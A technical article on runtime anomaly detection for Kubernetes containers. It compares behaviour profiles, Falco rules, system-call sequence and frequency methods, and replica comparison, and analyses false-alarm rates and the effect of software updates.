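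When harmless behaviour triggers an alert, someone can edit the profile to allow it. The web application in *An eBPF Adventure* has a page that runs the `ping` command through a shell, so every visitor who used it would trigger an alert until the operator added `sh` and `ping` to the profile. Allowing a shell adds considerable risk because shells can start almost any program. The profile limits this risk by also listing the allowed arguments, although an asterisk there would remove that protection. Rewriting the page to avoid the shell would be safer.

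Administrators' legitimate debugging sessions probably don't belong in a profile, because an intruder with stolen credentials would open the same kind of shell. Falco recommends treating its alert about terminal shells in containers as an audit record to read alongside other alerts, which is more sensible than ignoring such sessions or paging someone for each one.

### Keeping attacks out of the profile

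An allowlist includes any behaviour recorded during its learning period, even an attacker's. Deckhouse states that its profiles keep adding new behaviour until this period ends. If an intruder runs a program during that time, the profile will include it, and the intruder can run it again without triggering an alert. Roedig (2025), a researcher who works on Kubescape profiles, gives this as a reason for operators not to record their own profiles.

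Rules that don't need a profile reduce the risk because they work from the start. In Check Point's *Runtime Protection*, a demonstration guide, a test command triggers an alert before learning has finished. Kubescape also has rules that apply without a profile. Such rules detect only behaviour that somebody has already described, so an attack made up of ordinary-looking steps can still enter the profile. If an alert occurs during learning, the safe course is to discard the recording, start again from a clean container and find out how the intruder got in.

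Recording a profile in a test cluster keeps outside attackers away, but a malicious library in the image may run there just as it would in production. Comparing the profiles of successive versions is a more promising way to catch such a library. ARMO offers a beta feature that does this and lists new programs, domain names, external addresses and kinds of data access. If a small update makes the thumbnail service contact an unknown domain, a reviewer can investigate. This works only if somebody reads the comparison and the earlier profile recorded no malicious behaviour.

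After reviewing a profile, its owner can sign it. Kubescape's agent computes a checksum of the contents and verifies the signature before loading the profile, so an intruder can't quietly add a program to the list. In the lesson, the agent logged a warning that a profile signed with a self-made key "has been tampered with", because it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer. Warnings like that will soon lead people to ignore later ones. A valid signature proves only that the profile is unchanged, so signing doesn't remove any attack behaviour captured in the recording.

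### Recording during tests

Learning can also take place before deployment. Wan, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers*, built allowlists of system calls from automated tests. They ran a test suite against each container while the tool sysdig logged every call, and they copied the log at regular intervals to see when new calls stopped appearing. A script then turned the names of the logged calls into a seccomp profile. When they restarted the container with this profile, the kernel blocked any other call and returned an error.

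They tested eight Docker containers. The set of system calls stopped growing in less than two minutes, and producing a profile took less than eleven. The profiles allowed between 66 and 105 calls, compared with more than 300 under Docker's default, which blocked only 44. Trials of the containers' core functions set off no false alarms, and enforcement slowed the containers by 0.6% to 2.14%, slightly less than the default profile did.

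Even a simple container needs more system calls than its own program makes. Wan and colleagues recorded 24 system calls for Docker's hello-world container, which prints a message and exits. Docker made 22 of them while preparing the container, after applying the filter, and the program itself made only `write` and `exit`. Removing those 22 calls from the profile would stop the container from starting.

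The absence of false alarms is encouraging but unsurprising, since both the tests and the trials exercised ordinary functions. It gives little evidence of whether a full disk or an unresponsive server would trigger one. The two-minute figure is also low largely because there are few system calls to discover. A program that opens its tenth file probably makes no new system call, but the file itself is new, so a profile that also lists files and network destinations should take longer to settle.

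Wan and colleagues argue that blocking turns incomplete testing into a guarantee, because whatever did not occur in testing cannot happen later. This is true of system calls, but blocking restricts the application's own untested code as well as an attacker's. A call missing from the profile would take an analyst five minutes to handle in an alerting system, but blocking it might break the application's error handling just when it is needed.

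### Turning a recording into a seccomp profile

Kubescape can generate seccomp profiles from what it observes in a running cluster, but this feature is off by default. According to Deckhouse, the operator then saves the profile as a file, copies it to a particular directory on every host where the pod might run, and names the file in the pod's specification. The container can't start on a host that doesn't have the file.

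It is safer to start with a version that logs unlisted calls but allows them, and to refuse calls only after at least one cycle of backups and releases. Even a finished profile will be coarser than Kubescape's own list, because seccomp can't distinguish between files.

netidee's *Anomaly Detection without AI in Kubernetes* (2026), a report on an Austrian-funded project, describes operators turning off seccomp and AppArmor, another Linux mechanism for restricting programs, after overly strict rules broke production. Each update also requires new tests.

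### A profile from the software's vendor

Thousands of companies run Redis, and it is wasteful for each to work out separately what Redis normally does. Under the project that netidee describes, the vendor would do this once and supply the result, which the project's developers call a Software Bill of Behavior. SBA Research (2026), a research centre in Vienna, presents it as a companion to the software bill of materials, the list of components that some vendors already supply. The vendor ships the profile in the same package as the application. When the operator labels a pod with the profile's name, Kubescape skips learning the application profile and starts detection as soon as the container is ready.

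The developers don't accept a plain recording as a profile. According to iximiuz Labs, a recording is only evidence of what happened on one system during a certain period. To find out what a profile should contain, the developers run tests that exercise the application's functions, which should cause no alerts, and tests that imitate attacks, which should cause many. They then adjust the profile until the difference in alerts between the two kinds of test is as clear as possible.

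For Redis, their lesson runs 86 functional tests and 16 imitation attacks. All the functional tests pass, and according to the lesson, no false alarms are expected. The test program counted seven of the attacks as successful against Redis and eleven against KeyDB. Attacks that fail can still be detected, and the agent raised alerts for several attempts against Redis that the program counted as failures. Customers can also use the attack suite to check that their own monitoring works.

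Customers' systems differ from the vendor's, however. iximiuz Labs' *Consume an application incl. its SBOB on your own infrastructure* repeats the tests on a Kubernetes cluster with different storage, networking and file paths. According to the instructions, there should again be no alerts, but the lesson includes no measurements. Differences in configuration are likely to cause more problems than differences in infrastructure. The Redis profile includes port 6379 among the server's arguments, so a server started on another port deviates from the profile immediately. The lesson warns that results may differ if customers use very different settings.

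Patterns make a profile portable but less strict. The file format that netidee describes allows asterisks in arguments and paths, and netidee discourages listing system calls at all. This is probably sensible, because the calls a program makes can change with the processor, the kernel or the standard library. Vendors also have an incentive to write permissive profiles, since customers will complain about false alarms long before anyone complains about an attack that the profile allowed.

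Standardisation is at an early stage. In May 2026 the developers were testing five real applications and hoped to publish version 0.0.1 of a specification that summer. A second group, OWASP CycloneDX, has drafted *Blueprints (ABOM + BOB) Use Cases and Requirements*, which proposes adding the group's own Bill of Behaviors to a widely used format for software inventories. Vendors may be slow to write profiles until they know which format their customers will use.

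### Reading a Falco rule

One of Falco's written rules detects programs that were not in a container's image. In simplified form it looks like this:

```yaml
- rule: Drop and execute new binary in container
  desc: A program outside the container's image has started
  condition: >
    evt.type in (execve, execveat)
    and container.id != host
    and proc.is_exe_upper_layer = true
    and not container.image.repository in (known_drop_and_execute_containers)
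  output: >
    New program in container (program=%proc.exepath parent=%proc.pname
    container=%container.name image=%container.image.repository)
  priority: CRITICAL
  tags: [maturity_stable, container, process, mitre_persistence]
```

`rule` is the name that appears in alerts, and `desc` explains the purpose to whoever maintains the rule.

An alert occurs when every part of the `condition` is true. The first line selects program starts, and the second excludes programs that run directly on the host. The third checks whether the program's file is in the upper layer of the container's file system, which holds changes made after startup. This test works only with runtimes that use a layered file system called overlayfs. The last line exempts images on a named list, which the operator fills with containers that legitimately install programs while they run.

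`output` is the text of the alert. Falco replaces each name after a percent sign with a value from the event, such as the program's path. A good output line includes details the analyst would otherwise have to look up. Here, the parent program often suggests how the intruder got in. `priority` indicates how serious the alert is, which other software can use to determine whether to page someone or just store the alert.

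The `tags` group rules for searching and reporting. `mitre_persistence` is a category in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and `maturity_stable` means that Falco includes the rule in its standard package. As of July 2025, 25 of the project's 90 rules had that status. The others must be installed separately and often need more adjustment. Even stable rules can raise too many alerts. According to Falco's description of its rule about shells started by other applications, operators should set aside time to tune it, for example by considering how long the parent program has been running.

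### When a rule works better than a profile

Rules are better than profiles for behaviour that is suspicious in nearly any container, such as loading a kernel module or running a program that exists only in memory. They need no learning period, so they cover new releases and jobs that finish within minutes. They also work while a profile is still being learned, when the profile would record an attack as normal behaviour. Because a rule describes a particular danger, its alert can be more specific.

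For example, in one of the imitation attacks on Redis, the container looked up the domain name of a cryptocurrency mining pool. Kubescape raised an alert with severity 1 because the domain was not in the profile. A rule with a list of known mining domains raised a second alert, with severity 10. An analyst with a hundred unexpected domain names to check would want to start with the mining domain.

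If the container had looked up an unfamiliar domain registered that morning, only the profile would have raised an alert. Rule authors can't list every destination or program that a particular database doesn't need. Some rules are also narrower than their names suggest. Falco's rule for finding cloud credentials covers searches with `grep` and `find`, but according to its description, there are many other ways to read the files.

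Kubescape therefore uses both, and each rule has a setting for whether it requires a profile. A profile can also contain exceptions to a particular rule. If a database legitimately runs a program from memory, the operator can exempt that program and keep the rule for everything else in the container. The operator can also exempt the whole container, which is quicker but removes the rule's protection there.

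## Scoring sequences and frequencies of system calls

An allowlist can miss an attack that uses only permitted system calls. An intruder who takes over the thumbnail service's python3 process can open, read and send files with the same calls the service normally makes. But the intruder's code will probably make those calls in an unusual order or in unusual proportions. Some monitors check for this by scoring each new stretch of activity against a recording of normal behaviour.

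### Short sequences of calls

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) proposed scoring the order of calls. They had noticed that a program's complete run rarely repeats exactly, but short stretches of it recur constantly. The usual version of their method is called STIDE (sequence time-delay embedding). During training, STIDE slides a window of *k* calls along the recording, one call at a time, and stores each sequence. Later it slides the same window along new activity and counts the sequences it has not stored.

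Suppose *k* is 3 and the training trace is openat, read, mmap, close, openat, read, close. This gives five windows:

1. openat, read, mmap
2. read, mmap, close
3. mmap, close, openat
4. close, openat, read
5. openat, read, close

If the program later calls `openat`, `read`, `mmap`, `execve`, `close`, the trace has three windows. The database contains the first (`openat`, `read`, `mmap`) but not the second (`read`, `mmap`, `execve`) or third (`mmap`, `execve`, `close`), so the score is two mismatches in three. In a longer trace, `execve` would appear in three windows. Because one unfamiliar call can cause *k* mismatches, the alarm threshold has to be higher than *k* if a single harmless call should not trigger it.

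The original program stored pairs of calls instead of whole windows, recording which calls had followed each call one place later, two places later and so on. Pairs take up less space, but they make the program accept some sequences that never occurred in training. If the training data contain the sequences "openat, read, close", "openat, fstat, mmap" and "lseek, read, mmap", every pair in "openat, read, mmap" is familiar even though that sequence is new. For a trace of *L* calls, with pairs up to *k* places apart, the maximum number of mismatches is *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2). In one of Forrest and colleagues' examples, changing one call in a trace of eight caused 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

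They tested the method mainly on sendmail, a mail server with several documented vulnerabilities. They sent it 112 artificial messages that differed in length, content and destination, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, about 1,500 pairs were enough to describe all this activity. When they compared other programs with the sendmail database, roughly 5% to 32% of the checks failed. The method also detected several common intrusions into sendmail and the printing program lpr. The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, because they added every mismatch from a normal message to the database until none remained. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, also recorded programs while real users worked with them.

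A longer window captures more of the order of the calls. The program `ps`, which lists processes, failed 1.2% of checks against the sendmail database with a window of five calls, but 13.0% with a window of eleven. Harmless variation also produces more unfamiliar sequences in a longer window, so training takes longer. Abed and colleagues warn that the database can grow in proportion to the length of the trace. The sendmail database stopped growing early because the program is repetitive, but a program that does more varied work might keep adding sequences for days.

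The monitor also has to separate the calls of different threads. If two threads make three calls each, the kernel can record the six calls in 20 different orders. Most orders contain windows that neither thread produced, and which of these windows appear depends on how busy the processor is. Forrest and colleagues avoided part of this problem by tracing each forked process separately.

STIDE ignores arguments, so opening a photograph and opening a password file look the same. An attack that keeps to familiar sequences causes no mismatches. The alarms are also hard to use, because an analyst who learns that the sequence read, mmap, execve was unfamiliar still has to find out which program started and why. The monitor should therefore attach the original events to the alarm, with their file names and parent processes.

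### Counting calls without their order

The bag-of-system-calls method uses the same window but counts how often each call occurs in it, regardless of order. In the example above, the fourth and fifth windows both contain one close, one openat and one read, so the five sequences become four bags. With 40 different calls and a window of ten, there are about 10 million billion possible sequences but only 8.2 billion possible bags, so a recording of normal behaviour covers the possibilities sooner. However, the method misses an attack that only rearranges familiar calls within a window.

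Abed and colleagues tested two versions of the bag-of-system-calls method on a MySQL container. The first, described in *Applying Bag of System Calls for Anomalous Behavior Detection of Applications* (Abed, Clancy and Levy, 2016), analysed a finished recording. They designed the second to read the recording while the container was still running, but tested it on a saved copy. Both versions used windows of ten calls and divided the trace into epochs, each with a fixed number of calls. They raised an alarm if an epoch contained too many unfamiliar bags.

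| Abed and colleagues' results | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Calls recorded | 5,285,211 | 3,804,000 |
| Calls used for training | 185,000 | 875,000 |
| Different bags stored | 10,809 | about 17,000 |
| Unfamiliar bags per normal epoch (mean) | 16 | 33 |
| Unfamiliar bags per epoch under attack (mean) | 2,862 | 695 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0.58% | about 2% |

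The database is small. By Abed and colleagues' formula, each bag takes one byte per distinct call plus eight more, so 17,000 bags with 40 distinct calls need about 0.8 MB. Training was also much shorter than in an earlier experiment that used the same technique on a whole virtual machine and needed almost 59 million calls. This supports the argument that containers' behaviour is easier to learn because each container usually does one thing.

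The first version determined automatically when to stop training. After each epoch, it calculated how much the count of each bag had changed and compared these changes with those from the previous epoch. It stopped when the two sets of changes were nearly proportional, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, for two epochs in a row. Raising this threshold to 0.9935 eliminated the false positives but increased training from 37 epochs to 172. Abed and colleagues chose several such settings by intuition or trial, so anyone using the method on another application would have to find suitable values again.

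Their alarm thresholds also differed greatly. The first version used 10% of the epoch, or 500 unfamiliar bags. The second used ten bags, according to the paper's conclusion, although another passage gives ten times the epoch size, which no epoch could reach. One new call can appear in ten successive windows, so two such calls could exceed a threshold of ten. The attack that slowed the database down produced only 37 unfamiliar bags on average, so a threshold of 500 would probably have missed it.

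Abed and colleagues attribute the remaining false positives to MySQL, which did not always produce the same bags from the same workload. Some of this variation may come from their removal of process numbers before filling the windows, which mixed the calls of different threads while 50 simulated clients were using the database. Counting calls ignores their order within a window, but the processor's scheduling of threads still determines which calls fall into the same window.

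The second version continued learning after training by adding an epoch's unfamiliar bags to the database if the epoch raised no alarm. This lets the baseline follow gradual drift, but bags from an attack that stays below the threshold are also added, so the same attack causes fewer mismatches the next time. It would be safer to store new bags separately until someone has reviewed the software change behind them.

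### Adding file names and context

Neither the sequence nor the frequency of system calls can distinguish a web server that sends a customer a picture from one that sends an intruder the password file, because in both cases the server opens a file, reads it and writes to a network connection. In *Contextualizing System Calls in Containers for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection*, El Khairi, Caselli and colleagues (2022) therefore examine several properties of each call together. Their system, CHIDS, represents calls as a graph that preserves the relations between them.

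In a simplified graph of system calls, each point is a call with its file name, and a line connects two calls if one followed the other. Suppose that during training, a web server reads its configuration file at startup, and later reads pictures and sends them to visitors. The resulting graph contains the configuration file read and the network writes, but no line from one to the other. If the server later reads the configuration file and immediately writes to a connection, an allowlist of files and calls would permit both steps, but the graph shows that the sequence is new.

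An alarm about this new connection can include the file's name, which is much more useful to an analyst than a list of calls. But the sensor must collect the arguments, and the model must treat changing names such as `98113.png` and `98114.png` as alike, or nearly every request would add a point to the graph. Patterns that are too broad cause the same problem as Kubescape's `/*`, since they may group a secret file with a picture.

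El Khairi and colleagues tested their system on 20 attack scenarios, using 11,700 normal traces and 1,980 attack traces. They report that it outperformed existing tools with reasonable overhead. Attacks made up 14% of these traces, a far larger share than most operators will have in their own data.

### Learning from several containers at once

Many containers exit before a monitor has recorded enough to train a model. *CDL* (Lin, Tunde-Onadele and Gu, 2020) addresses this by combining data from containers that run the same application. It counts how often each system call occurs in each short interval, uses these counts to identify the application, and then trains one model for each application. If 50 copies of a service each run for ten minutes, the model can learn from more than eight hours of activity.

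The model is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original from them. It learns from normal data how the counts usually vary together. For example, a server that handles twice as many requests may make twice as many `accept4`, `read` and `write` calls, and a good reconstruction reproduces all three increases. The reconstruction is worse when the counts don't fit the usual relationship, so the monitor uses the size of the error as its score.

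Here is an invented example for one interval:

| | openat | read | write | connect | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal count | 40 | 200 | 30 | 2 | |
| Reconstruction | 38 | 205 | 29 | 2 | 30 |
| Count during an attack | 40 | 200 | 30 | 60 | |
| Reconstruction | 41 | 198 | 31 | 3 | 3,255 |

The monitor can report that `connect` caused almost all of the second error, which is a useful hint. But the network has no readable list of normal behaviour, so nobody can review it as they would an allowlist. Averaging can also hide small events, so a single `execve` among 10,000 ordinary calls may hardly change the error, even if it started a shell.

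Pooling the data adds risks. If the system misidentifies an application, it will compare its container with the wrong model. One compromised container can also contaminate the training data for all the others.

### Estimating rarity in fixed memory

Falco's rules have no built-in way to check how often something has happened before. *wip* (Kilby, 2024), a proposed code change whose title marks it as work in progress, would add a plugin for this. The operator defines a behaviour profile by choosing parts of an event, such as the program, its parent and the file it opens. The plugin estimates how often it has observed the same combination of values. A rule can use the estimate through a field such as `anomaly.count_min_sketch[0]`, where the number selects the profile. For example, a rule could raise an alert when a program starts and the estimate for its combination is below 10.

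A count-min sketch estimates how often each combination occurs using a table of counters whose size never changes, whereas exact counts would need more memory as new combinations appeared. Each row of the table has its own hash function, which turns a combination into a column number. When an event arrives, the plugin adds one to the chosen counter in every row. To estimate a combination's frequency, it looks up the same counters and takes the smallest value.

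Suppose python3 has started `/bin/sh` twice, and the counters for this combination contain 814, 3 and 57. All three values are too high because of collisions, which occur when other events use the same counters. The estimate is the lowest value, 3, because collisions have inflated it least. If the counters never decrease, the estimate can't be lower than the true count. Collisions therefore don't cause false alarms under a rule that flags rare events, but they can make a rare event look common, so that the monitor misses it.

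The size of the table limits this error. If the table has *e*/ε columns and ln(1/δ) rows, both rounded up, the estimate exceeds the true count by at most ε*N* with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where *e* is about 2.718 and *N* is the total number of events. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the table has 27,183 columns and five rows, and takes up about 0.54 MB with four-byte counters. After a million events, the estimate will almost always be within 100 of the true count. After 100 million, the limit is 10,000, so an event that has occurred only twice may no longer look rare.

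The operator can reset the counters regularly, use a larger table or count only infrequent events such as program starts. Resetting the counters also makes old behaviour look new again, much like the rolling window in Palo Alto Networks' product. A sketch does not distinguish training from detection either, so an intruder who repeats an action raises that action's count. Alarms are still fairly easy to understand, because Falco can print the event that matched the rule, but the operator cannot extract a list of normal behaviour from the counters.

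Kilby opened the proposal in April 2024 and was still revising it in June. Its discussion covers how to write the plugin and contains no measurements of detection or false alarms.

### What the test recordings contain

Researchers often compare these methods on old public recordings. The best known include the KDD data from 1998 to 2000, the University of New Mexico's from 1999, ADFA-LD from 2013 and NGIDS-DS from 2017. *Standardized container virtualization approach for collecting host intrusion detection data* (Röhling, Grimmer and colleagues, 2019) explains why good results on them can mislead. The oldest come from operating systems and programs that few people still run. ADFA-LD omits arguments, return values and thread numbers, and mixes the calls of all the processes on the machine, so nobody can use it to learn the behaviour of a single program. NGIDS-DS records times only to the nearest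 second, which can put calls in the wrong order and so change the sequences that STIDE measures.

The Leipzig Intrusion Detection Data Set (LID-DS) comes with the software for producing it. Each scenario contains one vulnerable program in a container, simulated clients that use it normally and, in some runs, an attacker. The scenarios include the Heartbleed flaw, password guessing, malicious file uploads and a MySQL flaw that lets users log in without the right password. The software starts the container, waits for it to settle and then records the container's system calls with sysdig. The attack begins at a random time, so a detector can't learn to expect it at a particular point. The recordings include arguments, return values, precise times and thread numbers, so researchers can test STIDE and context-based methods on the same data.

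Anyone can repeat the LID-DS recordings with newer software, which is a clear improvement on the older collections, but the normal behaviour is still simulated. Recording also starts only after the container has settled, so a detector trained on LID-DS has no examples of startup. In production, Kubernetes starts new pods all the time, and startup may be one of the largest sources of unfamiliar calls.

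In their demonstration, Röhling and colleagues recorded the MySQL scenario twice, for five minutes each time. The normal run contained 46,839 calls and the run with the attack contained 128,799. Counting all calls would separate these two runs, without using their order or arguments. Researchers should check whether such a simple method does equally well before they credit a complex model with a good result.

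### Regrouping calls before scoring them

In *I See Syscalls by the Seashore*, Frasão, Heinrich and colleagues applied ordinary classifiers to container recordings made with sysdig. They ran WordPress with ten vulnerable plugins and collected 100 traces by hand, performing each normal action and each attack five times. They trained five classifiers on half of the data. The best was a neural network, with 90% accuracy. It detected 85.7% of the attacks, and 93.3% of its alarms were correct.

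Those percentages correspond to 7 missed attacks out of 49 and 3 false alarms in 51 normal cases. That is 100 test cases, but testing on half of the 100 traces should have given only 50. Repetitions of the same action could also have ended up in both halves, which would make the test easier. Even so, the results are weaker than the near-perfect figures common in this field.

*A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework* (Tao, Tang et al., 2026) returned to the problem of mixed threads. Its system, ReSHID, sorts calls by the file, connection or other resource they concern before dividing them into short sequences. To do so, it has to match each process's number inside a container to its number outside. It also tracks file descriptors as programs open, copy and close them, because the same number can refer to different files at different times.

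In a ransomware recording, for example, one thread read a file while another overwrote it, but unrelated calls separated these steps in the original trace. After regrouping, the trace showed the program reading the file and then repeatedly writing over it. Regrouping also reduced the number of distinct two-call sequences by 48% and seven-call sequences by 80%.

Tao and colleagues recorded 1,309 normal samples and 329 malicious ones, then tested several simple classifiers on sequences of different lengths. The table gives F1 scores for two of the classifiers. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is a perfect score.

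| Calls in each sequence | Nearest neighbours, original order | Nearest neighbours, regrouped | Boosted decision trees, original order | Boosted decision trees, regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Regrouping helps greatly with longer sequences. But three of the four classifiers that Tao and colleagues tested scored best on single calls from the original trace, where order doesn't matter. With a simple classifier, counting calls may be a better starting point than storing long sequences.

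The complete ReSHID system did better than any of these classifiers. It first combines the sequences for each process, giving more weight to the most informative resources. A neural network then combines information from related processes. Over ten runs, the system missed 0.77% of attacks on average and had a false positive rate of 0.46%. Without information about related processes, the false positive rate rose to 5.4%, so the process tree described earlier is useful for detection as well as for investigating alarms.

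ReSHID learns from labelled attacks as well as normal behaviour. Its results show how well it recognises attacks after training on examples, which is easier than detecting a new kind of attack from a baseline of normal behaviour alone. An operator would also have to obtain suitable attack recordings, and with less than about 40% of the training data, ReSHID missed more attacks than one of its rivals. The normal samples came from everyday Linux activities such as managing files, and the team ran the experiments in its own laboratory. A production trial would have to include container startups, software updates and weeks of ordinary traffic.

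## False alarms, software updates and the choice of threshold

Even a false positive rate as low as ReSHID's 0.46% can produce more alarms than anybody will read, because a monitor in operation scores activity all day and nearly all of it is harmless. The rate also tends to rise after software updates, which many laboratory tests leave out.

### Why a small error rate produces many alarms

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a site with a couple of dozen users whose computers write a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so 20 records in a million belong to an attack. Even if a detector catches every one of them and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. The share of alarms that are true is

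P(attack | alarm) = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the base rate (the share of observations that belong to an attack), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. Because *b* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *d*. If Axelsson's detector caught only 70% of the intrusions, the share of true alarms would fall from 66% to 58%. If it flagged one harmless event in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2%.

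The same calculation works for containers. Suppose a host runs 48 pods and the monitor scores each pod once per 30-second window, which makes 138,240 windows a day. An intruder is active in one pod for two minutes, or four windows, and the monitor detects 98% of attack windows.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,382 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 138 | 2.8% |
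| 0.01% | 14 | 22% |
| 0.001% | 1.4 | 74% |

ReSHID's rate would produce about 636 false alarms a day. On a day without an intruder, every alarm is false, whatever the rate.

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he turned to studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded that most operators lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. By that standard, even a false alarm rate of 0.01% is too high for this host. He also compared published detectors with his target of one false alarm in 100,000. Most of the anomaly detectors missed the target by a factor of ten or more, but two methods that learned from the system calls of single programs came close.

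Precision, the share of alarms in a test that are correct, can hide the problem because it depends on the share of test cases that are attacks. *FedMon* (Zehra, Syed and Faseeha, 2025) reports 94% precision and 91% recall (the detection rate) for a detector that collects system calls and network events from three Kubernetes clusters. If half of the test cases were attacks, these figures would imply a false positive rate of 5.8%, or about 8,000 false alarms a day on the host above. If one case in twenty was an attack, the rate would be 0.3%. Predicting the workload requires the false positive rate and the length of the window it refers to.

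The length of the window can greatly change the false alarm rate. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of short stretches of activity, and a longer window of 45 stretches counts as abnormal when any one of them is flagged, about 60% of harmless longer windows will set off an alarm.

### What an update does to a learned baseline

El Khairi, Caselli and colleagues, in *REPLICAWATCHER* (2024), measured how often new versions of a program bring new system calls. They took the shopping-cart service of Online Boutique, a demonstration shop that Google publishes, and ran its last ten versions, which spanned nine months, for three hours each. Almost every version made a system call that the one before it had not. The update from version 0.6.0 to 0.7.0, for example, introduced `getrlimit`, which a program uses to look up its own resource limits. The new call came with routine updates to the .NET development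 kit and to a tool that checks the service's health.

Next they made three kinds of update to an online shop of their own:

- A newer version of Debian, the operating system in the image, brought a newer C library, which replaced `nanosleep` with `clock_nanosleep`.
- A newer version of the web server Puma replaced `select` with three other calls for waiting on connections.
- New code in the sign-up service checked customers' addresses with an outside Google service, which added the network calls `bind` and `recvmsg`.

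None of this is exotic. The third change also resembles an intrusion, since a service that never contacted the internet now does so.

The researchers ran three older detectors before and after these updates: STIDE-BoSC (their name for the bag-of-system-calls method of Abed and colleagues), the graph-based CHIDS, and CDL, which learns how often each call occurs. A separate comparison of detection without updates used 1,000 normal and 100 attack recordings of 30 seconds for each scenario.

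| Detector | Detection without updates | False alarms without updates | After the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIDE-BoSC | Most attacks | About 60% | Many more false alarms |
| CHIDS | At least 96% of attacks in every scenario | At most about 3% | Many more false alarms |
| CDL | About 40% of attacks on average | Low in most scenarios | Smaller increase in false alarms |

STIDE-BoSC did much worse in the comparison than in Abed and colleagues' own tests, where its false positive rate was about 2% or less. The comparison counted a recording as abnormal if any part of it exceeded the threshold, which probably explains much of the difference. CHIDS was the best detector until the software changed. El Khairi and several of his colleagues had built CHIDS, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure after the change.

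CDL handled updates better because a few new calls hardly change the overall counts. For the same reason, it missed attacks that made few calls, detecting 2% of the attacks in one command-injection scenario.

These measurements are from early 2024, and the newest of the three detectors dates from 2022. Newer systems such as ReSHID may handle updates better, but good results on a single version of the software don't show that they do.

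### Comparing identical pods

El Khairi and colleagues' remedy, a system called ReplicaWatcher, uses no recorded baseline. It compares each of the identical pods, or replicas, in a Deployment with the others during the same 30 seconds. An update changes all the replicas, but an intruder who gets into one should make it differ from the rest.

The researchers first recorded about 13 days of normal activity to choose what to compare. Call frequency, call timing and client addresses varied too much between healthy replicas. Lists of programs, command lines, files, directories and kinds of system call varied little, so ReplicaWatcher uses ten such lists. It compares two lists by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items in both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two. A replica's dissimilarity score for a list is one minus its average similarity to the other replicas.

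Suppose three of four replicas run only `apache2`, while the fourth runs `apache2`, `bash` and `uname`. The fourth shares one program out of three with each sibling, so its score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Each healthy replica has a similarity of 1 with two siblings and 1/3 with the fourth, which averages 0.78, so its score is 0.22. ReplicaWatcher combines each replica's ten scores into a distance from zero (the square root of the sum of their squares) and raises an alarm if any distance exceeds 0.3. With only two replicas, both would get the same score, so the operator couldn't tell which one the intruder was in.

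The researchers tested 13 attack scenarios on their own shop and on Online Boutique, with two to six replicas of each service and 30 to 50 simulated users. The body of the paper gives an average precision of 92.48% and a recall of 98.13%, while the abstract gives 91.08% and 98.35%. I use the body's figures because they match the averages across the individual scenarios.

The false positive rate hardly changed after the updates, as intended, but it was already high. The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with a test in which half of the windows were attacks, and they imply a mean false positive rate of about 9%. The rate ranged from 0.1% in the recommendation service scenario to 31.5% in the cart scenario. If the 48 pods in the earlier example were eight services with six replicas each, ReplicaWatcher would make 23,040 comparisons and raise about 2,060 false alarms a day.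 El Khairi and colleagues used one threshold for all the services but recommend setting one for each, which would help with services that raise many false alarms, such as the cart.

The method also depends on several assumptions.

Comparing replicas with one another assumes that they all run the same version. Kubernetes often replaces pods a few at a time, so old and new versions run side by side. The researchers suggest ignoring pods until Kubernetes reports that they are ready. That covers a short rollout, but some teams run a new version on a few pods for hours to see whether it works. Comparing only pods of the same version would be safer, although a single new pod would then have no other pod to be compared with.

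The assumption that every replica receives similar requests is realistic for a busy web service, but not for a single database or for workers that each process a different job.

ReplicaWatcher assumes that an attack affects only some replicas. Password guessing violates this assumption because the load balancer spreads the attempts evenly over the replicas. A malicious library in an update also violates it, because every replica receives the library and they all misbehave together. A detector with a learned baseline might flag the library's new connections, whereas ReplicaWatcher would treat them as normal.

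Detection also falls when an attacker does little in each window. The researchers measured this by running their own attacks on four replicas and varying the number of commands or requests in each 30-second window.

| Activity | 1 per window | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the container | 38% | 64% | 82% | 100% |
| Preparing files to send | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sending data out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
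| Removing traces | 63% | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| Reading forbidden files | 13% | 25% | 100% | 100% |

The last row follows from how the score is calculated from the lists. If each replica normally opens 20 different files and one of them opens a twenty-first, its score for file names is only 1/21, or about 0.05. The payment service already read a file in `/etc`, so reading a second file there did not change its list of directories. Sending data out was the easiest step to detect, but an alarm at the end of the window may come after the data has gone. El Khairi and colleagues also warn that stealthier ways of sending data would probably escape detection. Operators can test their own monitor as in this experiment, starting with one harmless test action per window and adding more until an alarm occurs.

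### Retraining after a release

Most operators who rely on a learned baseline will have to retrain it. In *Self-Supervised Machine Learning Framework for Online Container Security Attack Detection*, Tunde-Onadele, Lin and colleagues (2024) take the simple approach of training one model for each version of an application. Since Kubernetes records which image each pod runs, the monitor can keep using the old model for old pods during a rollout. Operators can also train the new model on test traffic before the release, though it will learn only the behaviour that the tests cover.

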